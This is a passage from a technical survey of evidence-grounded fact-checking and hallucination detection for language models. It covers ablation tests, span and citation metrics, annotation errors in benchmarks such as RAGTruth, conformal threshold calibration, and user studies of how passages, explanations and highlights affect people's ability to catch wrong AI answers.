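Deleting a passage from the sources does not remove what the generator already remembers of its content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some of the texts that they later supplied as sources. Three of the four attribution methods they tested, including ContextCite, then tended to give those texts lower scores. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether the model already knew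 each passage's content, and the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Abbas and colleagues got a better signal by comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. But this mostly detects what the model can produce without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without them for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of those claims.

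### Does the checker use the evidence it cites?

A checker can also reach a verdict from memory and attach a passage afterwards. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the sentences a checker cites and asking for a new verdict. If the checker then cites other sentences, the test removes those too, for up to four rounds. A checker that depends on its evidence should then switch to "not enough information".

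The table shows how much of each checker's original accuracy on FEVER claims remained after the removals. Lower is better in the last two columns, since a checker that labels a claim correctly without evidence probably relied on something else.

| Checker | Original accuracy | Share kept after one removal | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
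| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The results after one removal overstate the problem. The source may contain a second passage that supports the claim, or the checker may have cited the wrong sentence, so that removing it left the real evidence in place. Both explanations are less likely after four removals, yet GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Llama still kept many of their verdicts. Deng and colleagues did not test newer commercial models.

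The 89% for standard training is less surprising given that Deng and colleagues left out all FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", so this version of Llama had no training examples of the verdict it was supposed to switch to.

Their training method, REAL, supplies those examples. It presents each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the correct verdict. The model learned to depend on the evidence and lost almost no accuracy on FEVER. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after standard training. That test contained no claims labelled "not enough information", which favours a checker that rarely gives that verdict.

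*MiniVer-V* (2026), which checks claims in short videos, reports a checker that depended more on its evidence. Given only the video's own content, it labeled 153 of 195 claims "insufficient". This test was simpler because it withheld all outside evidence instead of only the passages the checker had cited.

A diagnostic could run the removal test on individual claims, which requires a second verdict for each claim tested. For c3, "No participant left the study early", it would delete s3 and run the checker again. If the verdict changes from "refuted" to "not found", it depended on s3. If it stays "refuted", the checker should have to cite another passage. If that passage also refutes the claim, it belongs in the evidence. If the checker cites nothing or an irrelevant passage, that suggests it relied on memory.

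The tool should not reject a verdict just because it stays the same after the first deletion. In the experiments with PDF documents, a rule like that would have rejected 86% of one model's correct answers in cases where the fact appeared twice.

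## Measuring the quality of evidence and the reliability of checkers

Deleting the sentences a checker cites shows whether its verdict depends on them. To test whether the checker cited the right sentences, researchers compare them with passages that people chose, or have a model judge them. Neither method is fully reliable, because annotators overlook hallucinations and models disagree about which citations are bad.

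### Scores for evidence

If the gold evidence consists of whole sentences, precision and recall count sentences, as in the earlier example of c2. For exact spans, Yu and colleagues count characters instead. Let G be the character positions in the gold evidence and P those in the checker's evidence:

precision = |G ∩ P| / |P|

recall = |G ∩ P| / |G|

The characters from all answers are added up before dividing, so long passages count more than short ones. The words that a checker marks in the answer are scored the same way.

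A higher overlap with the gold evidence doesn't always mean better evidence. For c1, "The trial enrolled 240 adults", suppose the gold evidence is all 47 characters of s1, "The trial enrolled 240 adults at two hospitals." A checker that quotes "enrolled 240 adults" (19 characters) has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.58. A checker that quotes "adults at two hospitals." (24 characters) has an F1 of 0.68, although it leaves out the number the reader needs.

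Citation recall and citation precision don't require gold evidence. ALCE, the citation benchmark mentioned earlier, calculates them with an entailment model:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support. A citation doesn't count if its statement lacks full support. It also doesn't count if the passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it.

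Suppose the drug-trial summary came with these citations:

| Claim | Passages cited | Full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1: "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | s1 | yes | 1 of 1 |
| c2: "120 adults received the drug" | s1, s2, s4 | yes | 2 of 3 |
| c3: "No participant left the study early" | s3 | no | 0 of 1 |
| c4: "The drug was approved in 2024" | none | no | none |

Citation recall is 2/4 = 0.50 and citation precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Citing s2, which is about pain scores, lowers precision because s1 and s4 are enough for c2.

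These scores suit generators, which should cite passages that support what they write. But a checker that correctly refutes c3 and shows s3 gets no credit for that claim under citation recall. A score for checkers must test whether the passages support claims marked "supported" and contradict claims marked "refuted".

### Right verdict, wrong evidence

Joint scores count a verdict only if the evidence is also right. FEVER's rule requires a complete set of necessary sentences. Deng and colleagues use a looser rule, called strict accuracy, which requires the correct verdict and at least one gold sentence. A checker that gives the correct verdict for c2 but returns only s4 as evidence would meet strict accuracy but not FEVER's rule.

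Even the looser rule can change which checker looks best. The table compares a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on FEVER in the standard way with GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training. SciFact contains scientific claims and the research abstracts that support or refute them.

| Test set | Checker | Correct verdicts | Evidence F1 | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Trained Llama | 90.0% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
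| SciFact | GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 70.3% | 82.5% |
| Climate-FEVER | Trained Llama | 84.5% | 44.7% | 61.9% |
| Climate-FEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 64.9% | 62.6% |

On both test sets, the trained Llama gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher when the evidence also counted. On Climate-FEVER, about 27% of Llama's correct verdicts came with no gold sentence.

A likely reason is that FEVER's recorded evidence is incomplete, so a model trained on it learns to return too few sentences. Deng and colleagues also trained a version with extra evidence sentences, added when at least two of three other models agreed on them. This version's strict accuracy on Climate-FEVER rose to 74.9%, but measuring only the verdicts would have missed the improvement because the share of correct verdicts stayed almost the same (84.8%).

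Gold labels sometimes lack evidence. In *EviDial* (2026), three models that predict depression each matched the gold label in 52 of 87 cases, and all three matched it in the same 42. Only eight of those 42 had sufficient evidence for the label. The evidence was partial or absent in 28 and contradicted the label in six. About 83% of the gold labels in the whole set lacked sufficient evidence, so the models' correct answers were no worse supported than the gold labels overall. A dataset like this is unsuitable for testing an evidence-grounded checker, because scoring against its labels would penalise a correct "not found".

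The opposite failure, good evidence with a wrong verdict, also occurs. In the cases from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge's reasoning refuted a claim but its verdict was "supported". For one such claim, about Labor Day, a validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported it, but the new verdict was also wrong.

In that study's easier test, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It chose the wrong label for 15, and validation rules overturned its supported or refuted verdict for the other 18. When a verdict doesn't match its passages, running the judge again is better than changing the verdict automatically.

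### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Many of the detection results in earlier sections rely on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 AI-written answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Annotators marked the words in each text that contradict the source or lack support in it. When two annotators independently re-examined 408 of the answers and summaries to create RAGTruth++, they found many spans that the original annotators had missed, raising the total from 86 to 865.

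Yu and colleagues then revised RAGTruth's whole test set of 2,675 texts and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. They used a language model to check the original labels, and two team members reviewed the 1,546 texts where its output conflicted with those labels. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated texts and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the original annotators had.

Many of the missed errors are small. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the generator wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another generator changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". The most common type, making up 39% of the new spans, was a generalisation that went beyond the source.

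When annotators miss hallucinations, good checkers score lower than they should. Suppose the original labels mark 100 answers as hallucinated when 168 really are. A perfect checker flags all 168, but its measured precision is 100/168 = 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75. A detector trained on the same incomplete labels may learn not to flag the errors that the annotators missed, and so get a higher score.

RAGTruth-Enhance probably favours checkers such as RT4CHART that are built on models similar to the one used to review its labels, because any hallucinations that both the annotators and that model overlooked are still unmarked. Yu and colleagues left 1,129 texts unchanged because the model agreed with the original labels, and checked only 70 of them. At most one of the 70 had a wrong label, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

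A dataset can fully test an evidence-grounded diagnostic only if it marks both the wrong words in the answer and the relevant passages in the source. RAGTruth and RAGTruth++ mark only the wrong words. FEVER and SciFact mark source sentences, but their claims are single statements with one label each. QASA, a set of questions about research papers, marks passages that support the answers. RAGTruth-Enhance is the only one of these datasets that marks both, but it marks source text only for contradictions, so it can't test whether a checker finds the right passage for a supported claim.

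### Labels also depend on the rule

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on which of their two rules is used, faithfulness or factual correctness. Three small models gave 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, and people labelled each answer for factual correctness. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers agreed well (kappa of 0.81). Language models then labelled the 900 answers twice, once with a prompt for each rule. The table shows the number of times these models disagreed with the human labels.

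| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: extra flags | Faithfulness prompt: missed | Factual prompt: extra flags | Factual prompt: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the 499 answers that people considered correct, mainly because they contained true details that were missing from the short reference answers. In a follow-up test, removing such details lowered the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. The prompts also differed in detail, but a more detailed faithfulness prompt brought no detectable improvement, so the difference in results came from the rule itself.

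Under the faithfulness rule, many of the "extra" flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most of the answers with additions, so it may have followed the faithfulness prompt less well than GPT-5.4. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't show which model followed it better.

Even with a fixed rule, some labels are wrong or open to interpretation. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two people reviewed a sample of cases where a model's verdict differed from the gold label. Both attributed 38% of these cases to a wrong or debatable label. The paper concludes that label noise alone could explain differences of less than about five accuracy points between systems.

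That limit is only a rough guide, because random label errors affect competing systems similarly and tend to shrink the difference between them. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because they can favour one kind of system, as RAGTruth's omissions favour detectors trained on its labels.

### Seven detectors on six tasks

A detector that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined 6,461 texts from six datasets and tested seven detectors on them. The tasks were answering questions with and without a supplied source, summarising, translating, writing biographies and describing structured data.

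MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences, and the table shows word-level F1 for the other five detectors. FaithBench consists of summaries that earlier detectors disagreed about. The third column is recalculated from the published scores and excludes the two tasks whose data comes entirely from RAGTruth.

| Detector | All six tasks | Without the two RAGTruth tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
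|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.397 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.541 | 0.387 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.361 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.338 | 0.761 | 0.310 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.319 | 0.053 | 0.225 |

The Llama model has the highest overall average, but the prompted GPT-5-mini is clearly ahead when tasks that resemble the Llama model's training data are excluded. GPT-5-mini also has the best average for whole sentences (0.691, compared with 0.638 for the next best). Reasoning before answering helped it considerably, since its word-level F1 was only 0.425 without reasoning.

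The averaging method also inflates some scores on RAGTruth. Huang and Lane average the F1 scores of individual texts, and a text without marked errors apparently scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. A detector that never marks anything would therefore score 0.80 on a dataset where 80% of the texts have no marked errors. Hallucinations occur in 96% of the PsiloQA detector's training examples, and it marks errors in nearly every text, which explains its score of 0.053 on RAGTruth summaries.

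GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 annotated spans. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 it missed, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If that is correct, at least 16% of the annotated spans aren't hallucinations, and GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the rest. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and it may miss the same hallucinations as GPT-5-mini. Marking part of a span is also an easy test to pass, since a detector that marked every word would score 100%.

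### One prediction, many scores

The same prediction can get very different scores depending on the units annotators mark and the formula researchers use to measure the match. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations cover characters, words, names or whole sentences. F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if they use the same units and formula.

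Annotators also disagree on exactly which words to mark. Belikova and Rykov took 154 AI-written answers that several annotators had marked, and scored one annotator against the words that most of the others had marked. The average character F1 was 0.65, and it fell to 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. On this dataset, a detector with a character F1 of 0.65 would agree with the majority about as well as a person does.

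Many disagreements were about length, with one annotator marking a phrase inside another's longer span. Belikova and Rykov therefore propose a score, Span Coverage F1, that accepts any prediction within a gold span:

precision = predicted spans that lie entirely inside a gold span / all predicted spans

recall = gold spans that contain at least one predicted span / all gold spans

If an annotator marks all of "No participant left the study early" and the detector marks only "No participant", the detector scores 0 on exact matching, 0.57 on character F1, and 1 on Span Coverage F1. The score of 1 seems fair, since the detector found the error.

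However, a detector that marks a single letter in each gold span also scores 1. In Belikova and Rykov's test, such a detector covered only 3.1% of the text in the gold spans on average. They recommend reporting the score alongside a measure of overlap.

For evidence in the source, it would make more sense to reverse the rule. A quotation that contains the whole gold passage gives the reader all the evidence, even if it is too long, while a fragment of it may leave out the decisive detail.

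### Checkers disagree about which citations to flag

A developer who has no human labels has to rely on a checker, and the choice of checker can strongly affect the results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer scientific questions, both on their own and with the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that search research papers and write cited answers. Five checkers then judged the same answers. The share of citations they found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

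Goo and colleagues tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. Recall here is the share of supported pairs that a checker accepted, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs that it flagged.

| Checker | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3B model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
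| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 0.25 | 0.97 |

On SciFact, AttrScore accepted almost half of the unsupported pairs, and DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the supported ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that false alarms account for much of the higher rate from strict checkers. That is plausible, but the SciFact error rates can't apply directly to the AI-written answers. A checker that rejected 75% of good citations would flag most of any normal answer, and DeBERTa flagged only about 18% of a sample of 300. It must have been much more likely to reject supported pairs from SciFact than good citations in those answers.

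Three of the checkers judged that sample of 300 citations. Agreement on what to flag is

agreement = 2 × flags in common / (flags by checker A + flags by checker B)

The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and DeBERTa 53, with nine in common. Their agreement is therefore (2 × 9)/(13 + 53) = 0.27. Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness, because agreement would have been only 0.39 even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 of AttrScore's citations.

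Strictness doesn't explain the other comparison as well. GPT-4o and AttrScore also disagreed about which citations were bad. GPT-4o flagged 20 and AttrScore flagged 13, but they agreed on only five. Their agreement score was 0.30, and the maximum possible with those counts was 0.79.

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few flags. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between GPT-4o and AttrScore runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Agreement on which citations to accept was much higher, at 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy when checkers accept nearly everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may agree more.

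Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of each cited passage makes the measured unsupported rate several times higher. A reported rate means little without the checker's name, its threshold and how much of the source it read.

### Setting a threshold from human labels

Goo and colleagues don't try to build a better checker. They keep an imperfect one and use human labels to decide when it should flag a citation. The checker gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and a program flags every citation with a score at or below a threshold τ. The developer chooses a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, and sets the threshold in three steps:

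1. Collect n citations that people have judged unsupported.
2. Score them with the checker and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set τ to the k-th score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th sorted score. If that score is 0.42, the program flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less.

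This works because if a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The program catches it if it lands in one of the first 90, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%. This holds however accurate the checker is, but a poor checker will flag more good citations. Statisticians call the method split conformal prediction.

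Using n + 1 instead of n matters when there are few labels. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold without this correction caught 85% of unsupported citations, and the corrected one caught 92%. The guarantee is an average over many calibration sets, so with one set of 99 cases, the true catch rate will usually be between 83% and 95%.

### When the new citations are harder

The guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the calibration cases. Goo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They calibrated AttrScore on 1,375 mismatched pairs from QASA, in which the passage came from the right paper but didn't support the answer. These pairs were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20, and the resulting threshold of 0.42 rejected the intended 90% of similar pairs.

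They then applied it to 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact, in which the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. These pairs scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught only 37% of them. Even a threshold intended to catch 98% caught 61%.

Raising the threshold to 0.83 brought the catch rate on the SciFact pairs back to 90%, but at a high price:

| Threshold | Unsupported SciFact pairs caught | Citations flagged in AI-written answers |
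|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 37% | 3.3% with OpenScholar, 6.1% with PaperQA2 |
| 0.83 | 90% | about 46% |

The last column counts all flagged citations, good and bad, because nobody labelled the citations in those answers. To get a rough estimate of the false alarms, suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. At the higher threshold, the program would flag about 460, including 45 of the 50 bad ones. The other 415 would be false alarms, or 44% of all the good citations, and a reviewer would read about ten flagged citations for each bad one found. The SciFact pairs are deliberately difficult, so the results for ordinary errors probably lie between the two rows.

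Goo and colleagues advise developers to recalibrate by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from their own system. But if developers label only flagged citations, every calibration score will be at or below the old threshold, so the new threshold can't be higher. The sample would omit the unsupported citations that the checker missed, which are the reason to raise the threshold.

A random sample of all citations avoids this problem but takes far more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means labelling about 2,000 citations.

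### Proposing a better passage

A claim may be sound even if its citation points to the wrong passage. So when the checker rejects a citation, Goo and colleagues' program ranks the other passages the generator received and has the checker test the best match. If the match passes, the program moves the citation to that passage and leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, it flags the citation for a person to review.

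In one case, a generator wrote that certain attacks "are used to identify sensitive information leakage", but cited a passage that mentions only training on potentially sensitive data. The program found another passage about how machine learning models leak information, and the checker accepted it.

Goo and colleagues tested several passage-ranking methods on QASA. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked as supporting the answer.

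| Ranking method | Top choice correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 models | 74–76% |
| BM25, a standard word-matching search | 69% |
| AttrScore's support score | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 models | 51–52% |
| Random choice | 3% |

BM25 is the default because it is almost as accurate as the best models and runs without a GPU. It does worse when the answer and the passage use different words. In the quarter of cases with the least word overlap, BM25 was right 30% of the time, compared with 53% for the better Gemma model. Like other similarity measures, BM25 can't tell support from refutation, so the second check is essential.

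That check depends on the checker's accuracy. On SciFact, AttrScore accepted about half of the unsupported pairs, so it could also approve a replacement passage that doesn't support the claim. A tool should tell the reader when it has moved a citation and show both the original and replacement passages.

QASA also makes the task look easier than it is, because every test case has a supporting passage to find. In the AI-written answers, most of the claims the program correctly flagged had no support in any of the supplied passages.

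## What passages do for people checking an answer

Because automated checkers make mistakes, a person often makes the final decision to accept or reject an answer. Experiments show that passages save people time, but whether people catch more errors depends on what else the tool shows and whether they read the passage.

### Full documents, passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 162 people check details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers created these by asking the same model for plausible but incorrect answers. For example, one article reports that feeding predators reduced their raids on the nests of a rare grouse from 53% to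 22%. The wrong version of that finding was a 35% rise in the bird's breeding success.

One group of 54 people could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a word-matching search (BM25), and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
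| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The small differences in overall accuracy are not statistically significant, but they hide a large difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers, and show the rates only in a chart. The last two rows are therefore estimates from the averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If d is the share of wrong answers caught, then

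accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2d − 1)

because the right answers that people accepted count equally in both figures and cancel out. For explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives d ≈ 0.41.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for a system that makes fewer errors. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment. Readers of explanations would judge about 95% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% for readers of full articles and 84% for readers of paragraphs. But readers of explanations would accept about 30 of the 50 wrong answers. Readers of paragraphs would accept only about 10, though they would also reject about 150 right answers.

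The prompt for the explanations told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even if the answer was wrong, though the model sometimes pointed out the error anyway. But the participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. A model asked for a fair assessment would probably mislead fewer people.

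For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Paragraph readers accepted fewer of the lists and summaries than the other groups did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to check them, in effect treating "not found" as "refuted". Splitting a list into separate claims, each with its own passage, might reduce this problem.

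### Help with searching and help with deciding

Irons and colleagues explain their results with earlier research on automation. Machines that find information usually improve people's work, but when they also recommend a decision, people can become less attentive and know less about the case, so they miss more of the machine's errors. The paragraphs only helped with the search, while the explanations recommended accepting or rejecting the answer.

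The trust ratings fit this account. People who read explanations rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the paragraph group. But they did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the articles or paragraphs.

The experiment can't confirm the account, however, because the explanation group also couldn't see the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against. A better test would give two groups the same passages and add a verdict for only one of them.

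### Adding a verdict to the passages

An older and smaller experiment comes close to that test. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, some saw an explanation by ChatGPT with a true-or-false verdict, and some saw both. ChatGPT had received the same paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

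People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, and reading the paragraphs took 2.5. The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for groups that didn't see it.

| Shown to the reader | Correct judgments when the AI verdict was right | Correct judgments when the AI verdict was wrong |
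|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Most evidence-grounded diagnostics resemble the fourth row. People who saw both the verdict and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the paragraphs. But when the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people who saw the paragraphs alone (43% against 54%), as the automation account predicts. With 16 people per group, this difference could be due to chance, and so could the eight-point gain when the verdict was right.

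If both differences are real, adding a verdict to the passages increases the number of correct judgments whenever the verdict is right more than about 58% of the time (11/19). ChatGPT in 2023 already did better than that. But adding the verdict also makes readers less likely to correct the checker when it is wrong. A tool could ask readers to judge the claim from the passage before showing them the verdict, but neither experiment tested that.

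The group that saw arguments for and against each claim was less easily misled, but it also benefited much less when the ordinary verdict was right. The arguments could also contain invented evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but cited Wikipedia as ranking him third when arguing for it. Showing verbatim passages from both sides would avoid this problem.

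### Links to sources

Many AI products give a link instead of a passage. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation giving supporting details, some with three links, and some with both.

| Added to the AI answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
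|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test had answered incorrectly. Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When an answer had both links and an explanation, the most common combination in AI search, people did only slightly better on wrong answers than with the answer alone (23.1% against 21.8%).

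Kim and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, participants who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Participants chose when to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Each link led to a whole page, and the researchers did not test whether showing the relevant passage would have helped more.

Participants could spot some errors without clicking a link. One AI answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself like this, 30.3% of participants' responses were correct, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, so differences between the questions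 may have contributed to the gap. Still, the result suggests that some readers will notice a contradiction if they can see both conflicting statements.

### Exact spans can make a wrong answer look right

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", includes the closest experimental test of exact, linked spans. The model repeats the user's question with the key facts marked, then marks the phrases in its answer that use those facts. The interface highlights each fact and its matching phrases in the same colour.

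The researchers asked 63 students to check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |

Judging by the reported variation and assuming groups of similar size, the drop in wrong answers caught is probably real, while the gain on right answers could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve overall accuracy if more than about 75% of the answers are correct, which they expect in normal use because models are usually right. Even then, people miss more wrong answers with highlights than without them.

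This result doesn't fit the automation account well, since the highlights only help readers find information and don't recommend a decision. A likely reason for the result is that highlights show where an answer's facts came from, but the error may be in how the answer uses them. Suppose an answer about the drug trial highlights "240 adults" and "half of the participants", then concludes that 140 adults received the drug. Both facts match the source, and a reader in a hurry may not redo the division.

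The highlights also came from the model that wrote the answer. A separate checker would test "140 adults received the drug" as a claim and should mark it refuted. The danger is greater with tools that highlight only matches and leave unsupported conclusions unmarked.

### Refuting passages and missing evidence

A refuting passage gives the reader a specific reason to doubt an answer. The CSIRO experiment probably included many, although Irons and colleagues did not label them. For the wrong answer "Alberta, Canada", the search also used the words "Location of the study", so it could easily have returned a paragraph placing the study in Scotland. It is therefore encouraging that people caught a high share of wrong answers when shown paragraphs, but Irons and colleagues don't report how often the paragraphs contained the correct fact.

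*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2025) directly tested passages labelled as refuting a claim. Its interface splits a sentence of an AI answer into claims, then shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict each one. Clicking an excerpt opens the paper at that passage, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim. The interface also separates a paper's own findings from statements for which it cites other work, and can often retrieve excerpts from the work cited.

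Fifteen doctoral, medical and master's students used this interface for one claim and, for another, a chatbot that answers questions about the same papers. After ten minutes with each tool, they rewrote the claim from memory to match the evidence. An outside expert who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims for correctness, giving an average of 4.13 with the interface and 3.07 with the chatbot. One participant said that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective".

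All 15 participants opened supporting excerpts, but only seven opened contradicting ones, although the interface displayed how many there were. A diagnostic should therefore show a refuting passage without requiring a click. The experiment can't show how much the refuting passages contributed to the better scores, because the interface differed from the chatbot in many other ways. The claims also had mixed evidence, so the study doesn't show how well people spot plainly false claims or wrong labels.

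After a "not found" verdict, a tool can also help the reader look elsewhere. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes a text editor that warns the user when an AI-suggested edit would add new information to a document. The user can then accept the edit, dismiss it, or open a suggested web search to verify it. In a test on business emails, this verification step led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits. For the claim "The drug was approved in 2024", a diagnostic could suggest a search of the regulator's records.

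None of these experiments tested a complete diagnostic, with a claim, a verdict and an exact source span, in which some verdicts were deliberately wrong. Researchers running such a test would need to report separately how often readers correct wrongly accepted claims and how often they correct wrongly rejected ones.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without the justification. The answers then fall into four groups, and for each group the researchers calculate the share of correct judgments with the justification:

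- v_FP: wrong answers that the rater had accepted
- v_TN: wrong answers that the rater had rejected
- v_FN: right answers that the rater had rejected
- v_TP: right answers that the rater had accepted

The measure is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate. The same rater scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 on this measure, which is no better than guessing.

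In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one, so the justifications didn't visibly help. Three language models judging the same answers without extra reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the justifications. Justifications may therefore help mainly when the rater can't solve the problem alone.

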